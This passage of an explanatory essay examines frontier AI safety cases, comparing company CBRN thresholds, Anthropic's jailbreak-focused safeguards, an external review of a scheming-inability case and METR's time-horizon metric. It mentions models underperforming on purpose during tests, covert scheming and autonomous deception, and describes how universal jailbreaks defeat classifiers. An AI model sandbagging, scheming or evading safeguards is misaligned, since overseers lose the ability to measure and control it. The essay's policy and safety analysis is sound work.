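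All of these claims have to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a small, seven-component part of the template and asked how sure a developer would have to be of each component. If the components are independent, overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each. Being 95% sure of each gives 0.95⁷, or about 70%. To be 95% sure of all seven together, the developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach that level for judgements about future events, and a full case has many more than seven components. Independent lines of evidence for the same claim would help, because the claim would still have support if one of them failed.

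### A short case for weapons assistance

The same structure applies to weapons. A hypothetical company has set its threshold at giving significant help to people with basic technical training, and wants to show that a new model is below it.

| Step | What the company claims | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Outside experts have identified the plausible routes to a weapon for a small group without specialists, and the points where such groups usually get stuck | The experts missed a route, or an easier way past an obstacle |
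| Proxy tasks | A set of harmless problems requires the same skills, and a model scoring below 45% could not help significantly | The problems leave out hands-on skill or the work of managing a whole project, or the 45% limit is wrong |
| Test results | The model scores 30% with its refusals removed and after additional training on similar problems | The testers did not bring out its full ability, or it underperformed on purpose |
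| Margin | Better prompts and tools will add at most 10 points within a year | A new technique adds more |
| Conclusion | The model will stay below the threshold for a year if the company keeps control of its files | Someone steals the files and trains the model further, or the company changes the model |

The company expects a score of at most 40%, which leaves a margin of five points. If its testers underestimated the model's ability by more than that, the argument fails, even if every reported score is accurate. A larger margin would make the case more secure but would force the company to add safeguards sooner.

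An uplift trial with novices would address the real concern more directly than the 45% limit does, but a small trial can't rule out a small chance of success. If none of 30 participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 participants with no successes.

Long-horizon planning matters for the threat models as well as the proxy tasks. Clymer and colleagues note that an AI system might devise strategies its testers never considered, and suggest that a developer could argue against this by showing that the system plans poorly. That argument is reasonable for a weak planner, but a safety case about weapons that relies on it can become weaker when the model gets better at planning, even if its score on the weapons tests doesn't change.

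### Above the threshold, the safeguards carry the case

When a model is below the threshold, the safety case can rely entirely on the model's inability to cause the harm. Above the threshold, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent people from using the ability. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in mid-2025 allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the existing thresholds or if the company had the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place. If Anthropic relied on those safeguards, it also had to test the model again to confirm that it didn't need still stronger ones, so it still had to argue that the model lacked the abilities covered by the next threshold.

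A developer may also be unable to tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers models that have crossed its CBRN threshold and those "for which crossing the threshold has not been ruled out". In May 2025, Anthropic's tests had not settled whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed it. Covering both groups is consistent with the burden of proof in a safety case, since safeguards become necessary as soon as the inability argument fails, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

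The report's top claim is that the safeguards meet the standard in Anthropic's policy, which required them to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic took this to mean it had to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in the way of that misuse. It set no numerical limit because it thought nobody could base one on solid real-world statistics. It counted only harm beyond a baseline of what attackers could have done with the tools available in 2023.

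Anthropic's argument assumes that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would pursue the kinds of weapon the company's safeguards were built to address. To get that much help, the attacker would need a universal jailbreak, which is a dependable way around the safeguards that works for most questions on the subject without making the answers much worse. The main sub-claim is that such jailbreaks will be hard to find and won't stay available for long.

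Several layers of protection support this sub-claim. Separate AI models, called classifiers, check what users ask and what the main model answers, and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Slower, more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, hires firms to look for them on public forums and black markets, and retrains the classifiers when it learns of one. It vets the users it exempts from blocking.

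The evidence for the classifiers came partly from a public challenge with eight forbidden questions. Of 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. But the challenge tested an earlier system. The classifiers that Anthropic released were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust. In Anthropic's automated tests, the new classifiers performed better than an earlier version on a collection of known attacks, but those tests can't show how well they would resist methods nobody has tried yet.

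Anthropic then considered seven variants of the threat and judged the most important to be an attacker using a publicly known jailbreak. The others were finding a jailbreak alone, buying one, abusing a trusted user's exemption, stealing the model's files, using a stolen copy that someone else had released, and piecing together help from harmless-looking questions. Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is reassuring mainly if an attacker needs help for weeks. Anthropic said its protection was weaker if a little guidance would be enough, and that it could not be confident how likely this was.

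Anthropic committed to reassess the safety case at least once a year and to watch for changes in the threat models, the safeguards and the availability of jailbreaks. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken the argument, it would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Outsiders can follow most of the reasoning, but they can't check the detailed threat models it starts from, because those are internal. In its announcement of the protections, Anthropic called the question of which measures to apply "far from solved".

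In the same month, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) showed how a developer might attach a number to such a case. Specialists first measure how long it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would still put in the time. Suppose 100 people would spend three months on an attack, 10 would spend six months and only one would spend a year. If a model cut the work from a year to three months, the number able to finish would rise from one to 100. If evading the safeguards added three months, the number would fall back to 10. The developer would convert this change into expected harm and compare it with a fixed limit.

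In their example, the developer also forecasts the risk a month ahead, so that it can repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk passes the limit. This is stricter than allowing 30 days after a problem is discovered. But the estimates of how long attackers would persist come from expert judgement, and Anthropic's doubts about quantifying the risk apply to them too. The calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards, or noticing when protection weakens, than for proving that the risk is below a given level.

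### The problem of arguing for a conclusion the company wants

The developer usually writes the safety case and also profits from the release. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how a similar arrangement failed in military aviation. Haddon-Cave, a British judge, led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's original manufacturers had written its safety case, and few of the people who flew and maintained the fleet knew that it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave concluded that people writing military safety cases tended to argue that equipment was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe, which produced "paper safety".

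Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* applies a similar objection to AI. It argues that writing a safety case makes researchers defend a model, and that a company would very likely go ahead even if it couldn't make a good case. It prefers a report that collects the best evidence for and against risk, which outside experts would review. An obvious reply is that this is too lenient. When evidence is scarce, a company could seem free to continue because nobody has shown that its model is dangerous, even though it would seem to have reason to stop if it had to show that the model was safe. Redwood Research accepts that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but expects a focus on safety cases to produce bad ones. Anthropic later committed to publishing risk reports on sabotage by its most capable models.

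Safety cases and risk cases can be used together. Clymer and colleagues recommended in 2024 that independent experts write a "risk case" against each system, so that a regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them. That history is a weak argument against using both, since the aim is to give somebody the job of finding the flaws. Haddon-Cave, who had proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", still called safety cases invaluable when used properly.

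### An outside review of an inability case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out this kind of challenge in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked them. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case.

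The reviewers found problems in the theory as well as in the tests. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion the reviewers used as a measure of severe harm. Although accidents don't show that a deliberate saboteur would get past the same checks, they show that one bad change can cause enormous damage when ordinary controls fail, which a list of threat models built around stealth would miss.

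The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They didn't publish figures, but a hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 50% of the time because the testers don't bring it out. Someone who initially thought both cases equally likely should be only about 66% confident, after a failure, that the model lacks the ability. If better elicitation reduced the second failure rate to 5%, the same result would justify 95% confidence. The reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use. They also noted that Google DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

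The reviewers held the case to a demanding standard for published research. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on a release, and the company may have had supporting analyses that it did not publish. Their stronger objection was that some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe also make a product more useful, so the developer was undermining its own argument by working to add them. The same objection applies to any safety case that depends on a model being poor at long-horizon planning.

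Feakins and colleagues think these cases also start too late in a model's life. Engineers judge an aircraft engine's safety by the decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of failure, not just by its final tests. Similarly, a weapons case would include evidence from training, such as what the developer did to limit dangerous knowledge in the training data. Buhl and colleagues also recommend drafting the case during development and updating it after release, although their main example is the decision to release a model.

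### How safe is safe enough?

None of these methods determines how much risk a safety case may accept. Engineering standards for cars and aircraft specify how much evidence a given level of danger requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI. Goemans and colleagues wrote "no unacceptable cyber risk" instead of giving a number because they thought a number would suggest more precision than the tests could support. They left someone outside the case to decide what risk is acceptable given the model's benefits.

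Other industries offer partial answers. Clymer and colleagues recommend following aviation, where regulators set lower probability limits for more severe harms. Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle that a company must reduce risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under this principle, a developer has a reason to keep adding safeguards even when nobody can measure the total risk, but someone still has to decide what cost is disproportionate when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

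Google DeepMind had written that society should decide which harms count as severe. The external reviewers could not assess the safety case without a definition of severe harm, so they wrote their own. They said that until society decides, a developer must at least specify the scale of harm its safety case covers.

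## Late 2024 to 2025: companies define weapons thresholds by actor, baseline and weapon

The first weapons thresholds were loosely defined, and an inability argument can be no more precise than the threshold it refers to. Between October 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their thresholds, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their own. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frontier safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds.

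The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the definitions of six member companies and found that all describe, with slight variations, a model that significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, relative to other available resources. Five things can still vary within that description: who gets the help, what the testers compare it with, which weapon it leads to, which stages of the work it covers, and how much help is too much.

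Anthropic began stating capability thresholds separately in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. It added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, in March 2025 and kept both in version 2.2 that May. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four-step scales of 2023 with two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind set a single level, "CBRN uplift level 1", in version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. The other definitions come from Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025).

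| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | Which weapon | Which stages | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 | Any CBRN weapon | Obtaining, producing or deploying | "Significantly" assists |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Not stated | Any CBRN weapon, including new designs | Development | "Substantially" uplifts |
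| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | Creation | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to do it |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone through connected equipment | Not stated | Highly dangerous novel threats, or, for a model working alone, regulated or novel biological ones | Development, or the whole engineering cycle | Enables or completes it |
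| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Any CBRN threat | Development, preparation or execution | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, critical | Small groups with low or moderate skill, or well-resourced experts | Existing resources, including existing AI models | Biological and chemical weapons | An essential part of the path to an attack | "Uniquely" enables |
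| Microsoft, high | People with a science education for known threats, PhD-level experts for novel ones | Tools available now, including downloadable AI models | Any CBRN threat | Development and delivery | "Meaningful" uplift |
| Amazon, critical | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | Any CBRN weapon | Production and deployment | "Material" uplift, enough to succeed "reliably" |
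| xAI, release limit | Ordinary users | No comparison | Biology and chemistry questions on a restricted list | The topics on the list | Answers 1 in 20 or more |

The companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. A model at CBRN-3 or at OpenAI's High level needs stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI halts development at its Critical level until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. Meta stops development at its critical level if it can't reduce the risk. At the level below, it withholds the model from release.

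### One imagined model, four verdicts

Suppose a new model helps science graduates but not experts. Testers set a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for making a known biological weapon. Among biology graduates, 4% succeed with textbooks and a search engine, 12% with the best AI model that anyone can already download, and 15% with the new model. Specialists succeed 60% of the time with or without the new model. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the exercise represents the real task well and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

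| Definition | Relevant comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | 15% against 4% | Probably crossed, if a nearly fourfold gain is "significant" |
| OpenAI, High | 15% against 4% | Probably crossed, if a 15% success rate counts as enabling novices |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | 15% against 4%, converted into expected harm | Impossible to tell from the published wording |
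| Microsoft, high | 15% against 12% | Probably not crossed |

Given the same results, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to add safeguards that Microsoft could omit. Microsoft's verdict differs because it measures the uplift a model gives beyond what people can already get, including from downloadable models. Google DeepMind would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many people each successful attack would kill, then compare the result with a figure for "severe scale" that it hasn't published.

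Small changes to the example alter the verdicts again. Physics graduates would still have the basic science background that Anthropic describes, but OpenAI requires a *relevant* one. If the exercise stood in for a radiological weapon, OpenAI would have no threshold to apply. Amazon would probably pass the original model even against the 4% baseline, because someone who fails 85% of the time does not reliably produce a weapon.

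The opposite model would do nothing for graduates but raise the specialists' success from 60% to 80%. This is worrying because specialists are the people most likely to complete a weapon. Yet the model would fall outside CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High level, which both concern people with basic training. Microsoft would rate it medium, which requires no extra mitigation. The model would reach CBRN-4 only if it brought a whole team close to the standard of a leading state programme. Google DeepMind's wording could cover it, because a specialist working alone may have very little money.

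### Who counts as a novice

The Frontier Model Forum reported that companies fully agree on measuring uplift for low-skilled attackers but only partly agree on measuring it for experts. Anthropic says it focuses on low-skilled attackers because help at the CBRN-3 level could greatly increase the number of people able to cause damage with such weapons, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

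Even when companies agree to define a threshold by a low-skilled attacker, the term can cover people with very different levels of knowledge. The less an attacker knows, the more the model has to supply, so a model reaches a threshold written for complete beginners later than one written for graduates. Microsoft accounts for this by rating meaningful help with a known threat for someone with a science education as high risk, and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person as critical. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" could be a school-leaver or a chemistry professor asking about biology, and a trial that recruited school-leavers would give a very different result from one that recruited professors.

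Anthropic describes the attacker in the most detail, as someone with money, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the start. A year leaves time to fail, learn and try again, and a test that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce a project that long.

Google DeepMind sorts attackers by resources instead. Its first framework had separate biosecurity levels for non-experts and for experts with PhDs, but version 3.0 refers only to actors with low to medium resources. The published definition leaves unclear how to classify people whose money and skill don't match, such as a rich amateur or a poor virologist. Sorting by resources does help Google DeepMind decide how much security to recommend for the files of a model that reaches the threshold. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it, so it recommends a fairly modest level.

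The definitions don't specify what share of the group has to benefit. In the imagined trial, the 15% who succeeded might be the most able graduates, while the typical graduate made no progress. simeon_c raised this objection in 2023 about the word "most" in an early proposal. The later definitions mostly avoid the objection by leaving the proportion out, but that doesn't make them easier to apply.

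### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each use a fixed baseline, but set it at different points in time. OpenAI uses 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, while Anthropic uses 2023. Anthropic's phrase "2023-level online resources" leaves unclear whether that year's chatbots count. Anthropic's first policy had excluded other companies' language models from the comparison.

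Google DeepMind removes generative AI from the baseline without naming a year. Its baseline and OpenAI's would diverge if other tools improved, because OpenAI's measure of uplift includes everything that has changed since 2021 and not just what AI adds. Suppose a new scientific database, with no AI in it, had doubled the graduates' success rate without AI from 4% to 8% since 2021. OpenAI would still compare the model's 15% with 4%, and so would count the database's contribution as part of the uplift. Google DeepMind would compare it with 8%.

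Neither baseline is easy to test against. Testers cannot give a control group the internet of 2021. They can forbid chatbots and block AI-written search results, but they have to trust people to comply, and the web now contains a lot of model-written text. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that its comparison "is hard to make in practice" and describes the 2023 baseline as a way to clarify what the threshold means. A moving baseline is more practical because the control group can use whatever people use now.

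A fixed baseline also becomes less informative over time. Once ordinary models exceed it, later models of similar ability will too, so exceeding it no longer shows whether a release changes the situation. A moving baseline instead allows risk creep. The Frontier Model Forum left the choice open.

The companies with fixed baselines still take other developers' models into account when they decide what to do about a model that has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when it judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI has a similar clause with tighter conditions. It must rigorously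 confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This separation is sensible. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on what competitors have released, but whether withholding the model would protect anyone does. Microsoft and Meta mix the two questions by including existing models in the baseline, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold because other dangerous models exist. Keeping the questions separate at least leaves a record that the model is dangerous, even if the company then releases it with weaker safeguards than it first promised.

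### What dropped out of the 2023 idea

Shevlane and colleagues defined weapons acquisition to include gaining access to existing weapons as well as building new ones. By 2025, most company definitions covered only building new ones. OpenAI's High level concerns creating a threat, Microsoft's levels concern developing and delivering one, and Amazon's threshold concerns producing and deploying a weapon. Meta mentions procurement in one scenario, but only for well-resourced groups with high skill.

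Anthropic kept the older idea, though not consistently. The summary table in its policy refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" CBRN weapons, while the detailed definition refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Help with obtaining a weapon is therefore enough to meet the detailed definition, but the summary also requires help with deploying it.

The omission matters because getting hold of an existing weapon takes different abilities. Someone has to find people, deceive or pay them, move money and goods, and go unnoticed for months. These tasks depend much more on long-horizon planning than on scientific knowledge, so a model could be very good at them without scoring any higher on a biology test. One reason for the omission may be that developers consider theft or purchase less likely because existing weapons are better guarded than knowledge, but the policies don't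 include that argument.

OpenAI also narrowed the range of weapons its thresholds covered. Its 2023 scale had included all four CBRN types. In April 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons into a "research category" for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet its criteria for a threshold. OpenAI gave two main reasons. The physical barriers are high, because a working nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, scarce material and specialised equipment. The company also couldn't build proper tests, because nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. It continued to train its models to refuse high-risk questions on the subject, test those refusals and plan work with the US government.

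The first reason is fairly good and concerns the size of the risk, but the second concerns only whether OpenAI can measure it. OpenAI sets a threshold for an ability only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, so a serious danger can go without a threshold because it is hard to test. Oddly, OpenAI's weapons wording still mentions access only in the research category, which covers a model that significantly speeds up the "development of or access to a nuclear threat" while remaining undetected.

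OpenAI differs less from the companies that kept all four weapon types than their lists of types suggest. Anthropic's CBRN-4 nominally covers all four, but its working definition covers only biology. A model meets it by bringing a team with the skills of new PhD biologists close to the performance of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. OpenAI also uses biological tests as indicators for its combined biological and chemical category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Meta leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. xAI includes them among its concerns but judged the added risk acceptable, citing controls on nuclear material and its reasonable confidence that its models had not learned from secret nuclear information.

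The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also stopped counting some help for experts. It drops the low and medium levels because they had played no part in how the company ran its safety work. Helping experts with known threats used to earn a medium rating and now earns none. A novel threat counts only if it is "highly dangerous", and then at the Critical level. Removing the medium rating changed little about what OpenAI could release, but it took away a public sign that a model had begun to help trained people.

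### Words without numbers

The terms "significant", "meaningful" and "material" all leave the amount of help to the company's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that this ambiguity requires developers to decide what level of uplift is acceptable, and that the subjectivity may make it hard to compare companies. It suggested that the industry try to agree on what "significant" means, but did not propose a figure.

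Anthropic also wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It keeps a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Forum. The threshold may therefore be more specific than its public description. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it had defined its thresholds. Secrecy is reasonable because attackers could learn from the list which kinds of help matter most, but it prevents the public from checking whether Anthropic has kept to the list.

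The verbs in these thresholds matter as much as the adverbs because they determine how far the person being helped has to get. CBRN-3 might cover a model that *assists* somebody who still fails. OpenAI's High level requires help that *enables* novices to create the threat, so presumably somebody has to be able to succeed. Amazon requires them to succeed reliably. A safety case written for one of these thresholds therefore wouldn't carry over to another.

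Meta defines "uniquely enable" to mean that the threat scenario would not happen without this particular model. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticized the phrase, asking whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Taken literally, the definition means that if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would uniquely enable the threat. But Meta uses the phrase only to decide when to stop development. It classes a model that gives "significant uplift" without being essential as high risk and wouldn't release it, so the narrow wording matters less than the criticism suggests.

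Meta's process for handling a model that reaches the critical level looks weaker. Meta pauses and checks whether other barriers stand between the scenario and a catastrophe. If they do, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and retests the model, which can then move down to high. The check is reasonable, because a model that can carry out one part of an attack may not be able to complete it. However, it allows Meta to rewrite a threshold after a model has crossed it, when the pressure to continue is greatest.

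Google DeepMind's definition has no adverb specifying how large the uplift must be. Any uplift counts if it leads to enough additional expected harm, which makes this definition the closest to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommended. It also avoids counting a large uplift on an easy step, which would add little expected harm. However, it gives no number for "severe scale", so it is still vague, but about the amount of harm instead of the amount of help.

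Companies used numerical thresholds elsewhere in the same documents. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic set its upper threshold for AI research at two years' worth of average progress in one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Companies can define these thresholds as multiples of a measured trend in AI progress, but they have no comparable record of attempts and successes for weapons.

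*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in established industries. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and many elements were missing or under-specified. According to the paper, low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores cover whole frameworks, so they don't directly measure the wording of any single threshold.

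### The case for a number and the case for judgement

xAI did set a number. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which it had built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also put figures on the harm it was most concerned about, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In December 2025, xAI issued a new framework to comply with a Californian law, and again described its approach as quantitative.

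A numerical threshold is attractive because a company can't reinterpret it after seeing the result. If a model answers 8% of the questions, it has failed, regardless of the launch date. An outsider with access to the test could check the claim, and different models would face the same standard. By contrast, a company that has promised only to watch for "significant" uplift can decide that a fourfold gain isn't significant.

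But xAI's number measures how often a model refuses, not how much it could help. A model that gives expert answers to 4% of the questions passes, while one that gives useless answers to 10% fails. The 5% limit is also lenient as a test of safeguards. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of at least one answer, and someone who tried 60 would have a 95% chance. Real refusals aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but they show why an average over single questions is a poor guide to how often a persistent user would succeed.

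*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, on the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied when users were trying to get around the safeguards, or say whether it met the limit. It called the company's thresholds "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. This is harsh but mostly fair. However, the fault lies in what xAI chose to measure, and a numerical threshold based on a good uplift trial would not share it. Qualitative thresholds can have the same problem. Microsoft's lowest CBRN level includes a model that "does not respond" to questions about weapons, which describes its willingness to answer as much as its ability.

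Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the understanding of risk is still developing. Meta makes the stronger argument that the science of testing isn't yet robust enough to measure uplift definitively, so experts have to weigh the evidence and senior staff have to approve the conclusion. Anthropic had learned something similar from experience, and in version 2.0 of its policy it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It reasoned that a predefined test could miss a new risk or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

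OpenAI combines the two approaches. For its automated tests, it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of company leaders then reviews the scores with any other evidence, and can ask for slower and more expensive studies before advising on whether the model has crossed the threshold. This uses numbers where they are most reliable, as a trigger for a decision, and leaves people to judge what counts as "meaningful". It would work better if OpenAI published the scores in the policy, because outsiders can't currently tell from that document how much evidence the group would need to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold.

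## 2024 to 2026: long-horizon planning is measured by task length

Between 2024 and 2026, developers and outside testers mostly measured long-horizon planning by how long a task would take a skilled person. Specifying an attacker, a baseline or a weapon is harder for a planning threshold than for a weapons threshold, because a model that can run one kind of long project can probably run others.

Anthropic had used task length from the start, basing its 2023 autonomy threshold on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, reduced this threshold to a checkpoint. A model that could do a wide range of software tasks of that length would no longer automatically need stronger safeguards, but Anthropic would test it more closely and speed up work on those safeguards. The binding threshold now concerned AI research, and a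 model would cross it by fully automating an entry-level researcher's job or dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute.

The change made sense because plenty of ordinary software tasks take two to eight hours, and a model can do them long before it could run a weapons project or survive outside its developer's control. But the change also meant that no task length would require Anthropic to add protections.

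### Why OpenAI set no threshold for planning

In April 2025, OpenAI split its old scale for model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a "Tracked Category", which has thresholds and required safeguards. Self-replication and "Long-range Autonomy" joined nuclear and radiological weapons among the research categories, which have no thresholds. OpenAI defines Long-range Autonomy as a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise one of OpenAI's High-level threats. OpenAI gives a cyberattack as an example, and the actions may include deceiving people.

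OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The framework doesn't grade Long-range Autonomy against each of them, so the last column here is an interpretation.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How Long-range Autonomy fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | There are paths, but they run through cyberattacks or weapons, which OpenAI already tracks |
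| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Fails, since nobody had tests of long plans that did this |
| Severe | A plausible threat model within the area that leads to severe harm | Doubtful for planning alone, but clear when the model has another dangerous ability |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably passes |
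| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right | Depends on what the plan is for |

OpenAI explained that the threat models for Long-range Autonomy and self-replication were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations, so the clearest shortfall is in measurement. The threat models are weak because long-horizon planning is such a general ability. OpenAI could describe a distinct danger from self-improvement, in which AI capabilities accelerate faster than anyone can keep track of. It had no equivalent for planning, because the harm depends on the goal.

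A model meets the definition of Long-range Autonomy if it can carry out enough steps for a High-level threat, but the number of steps depends on the threat. An intrusion into a computer network might take days and a weapons project a year, so a model could plan well enough for the first but not nearly well enough for the second.

Planning still matters in OpenAI's policy. If a model reaches a High or Critical level in any tracked category, the company must write a report on its safeguards against the model itself causing the harm. In the report, OpenAI can argue that the model can't carry out the tasks involved autonomously. Poor planning then counts as a safeguard, which OpenAI loses as its models improve. The company deferred deciding how the category should affect release. Google DeepMind's levels for stealth and situational awareness don't specify a plan length either.

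### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), published a month before OpenAI's revision, proposed the time horizon, the closest thing to the missing measurement. METR has used it ever since to compare models.

The study began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A one-minute task is to find a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a 56-minute task, the solver has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. A few tasks take up to 30 hours.

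METR then hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and timed them on the tasks, giving them broadly the same instructions and tools as the models. Of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one unusually slow person (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). For 21 tasks without usable timings, researchers estimated the length.

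Each model then attempted each task about eight times, working on its own with a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and passes the results back to it. METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve to the results. In terms of odds, the formula is

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β,

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are one to one, so the model succeeds half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

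A model's horizon depends on how reliable it has to be. A hypothetical model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% reliability and β equal to 1 has odds of success equal to 16 hours divided by the task length. An 80% chance of success requires odds of four to one, which the model has on tasks of 16 ÷ 4 = 4 hours. A 99% chance requires odds of 99 to one, which reduces its horizon to 16 ÷ 99 hours, or about 10 minutes.

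Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a different curve. He suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. A model with a half-life of 16 hours would then complete half of 16-hour tasks and a quarter of 32-hour tasks.

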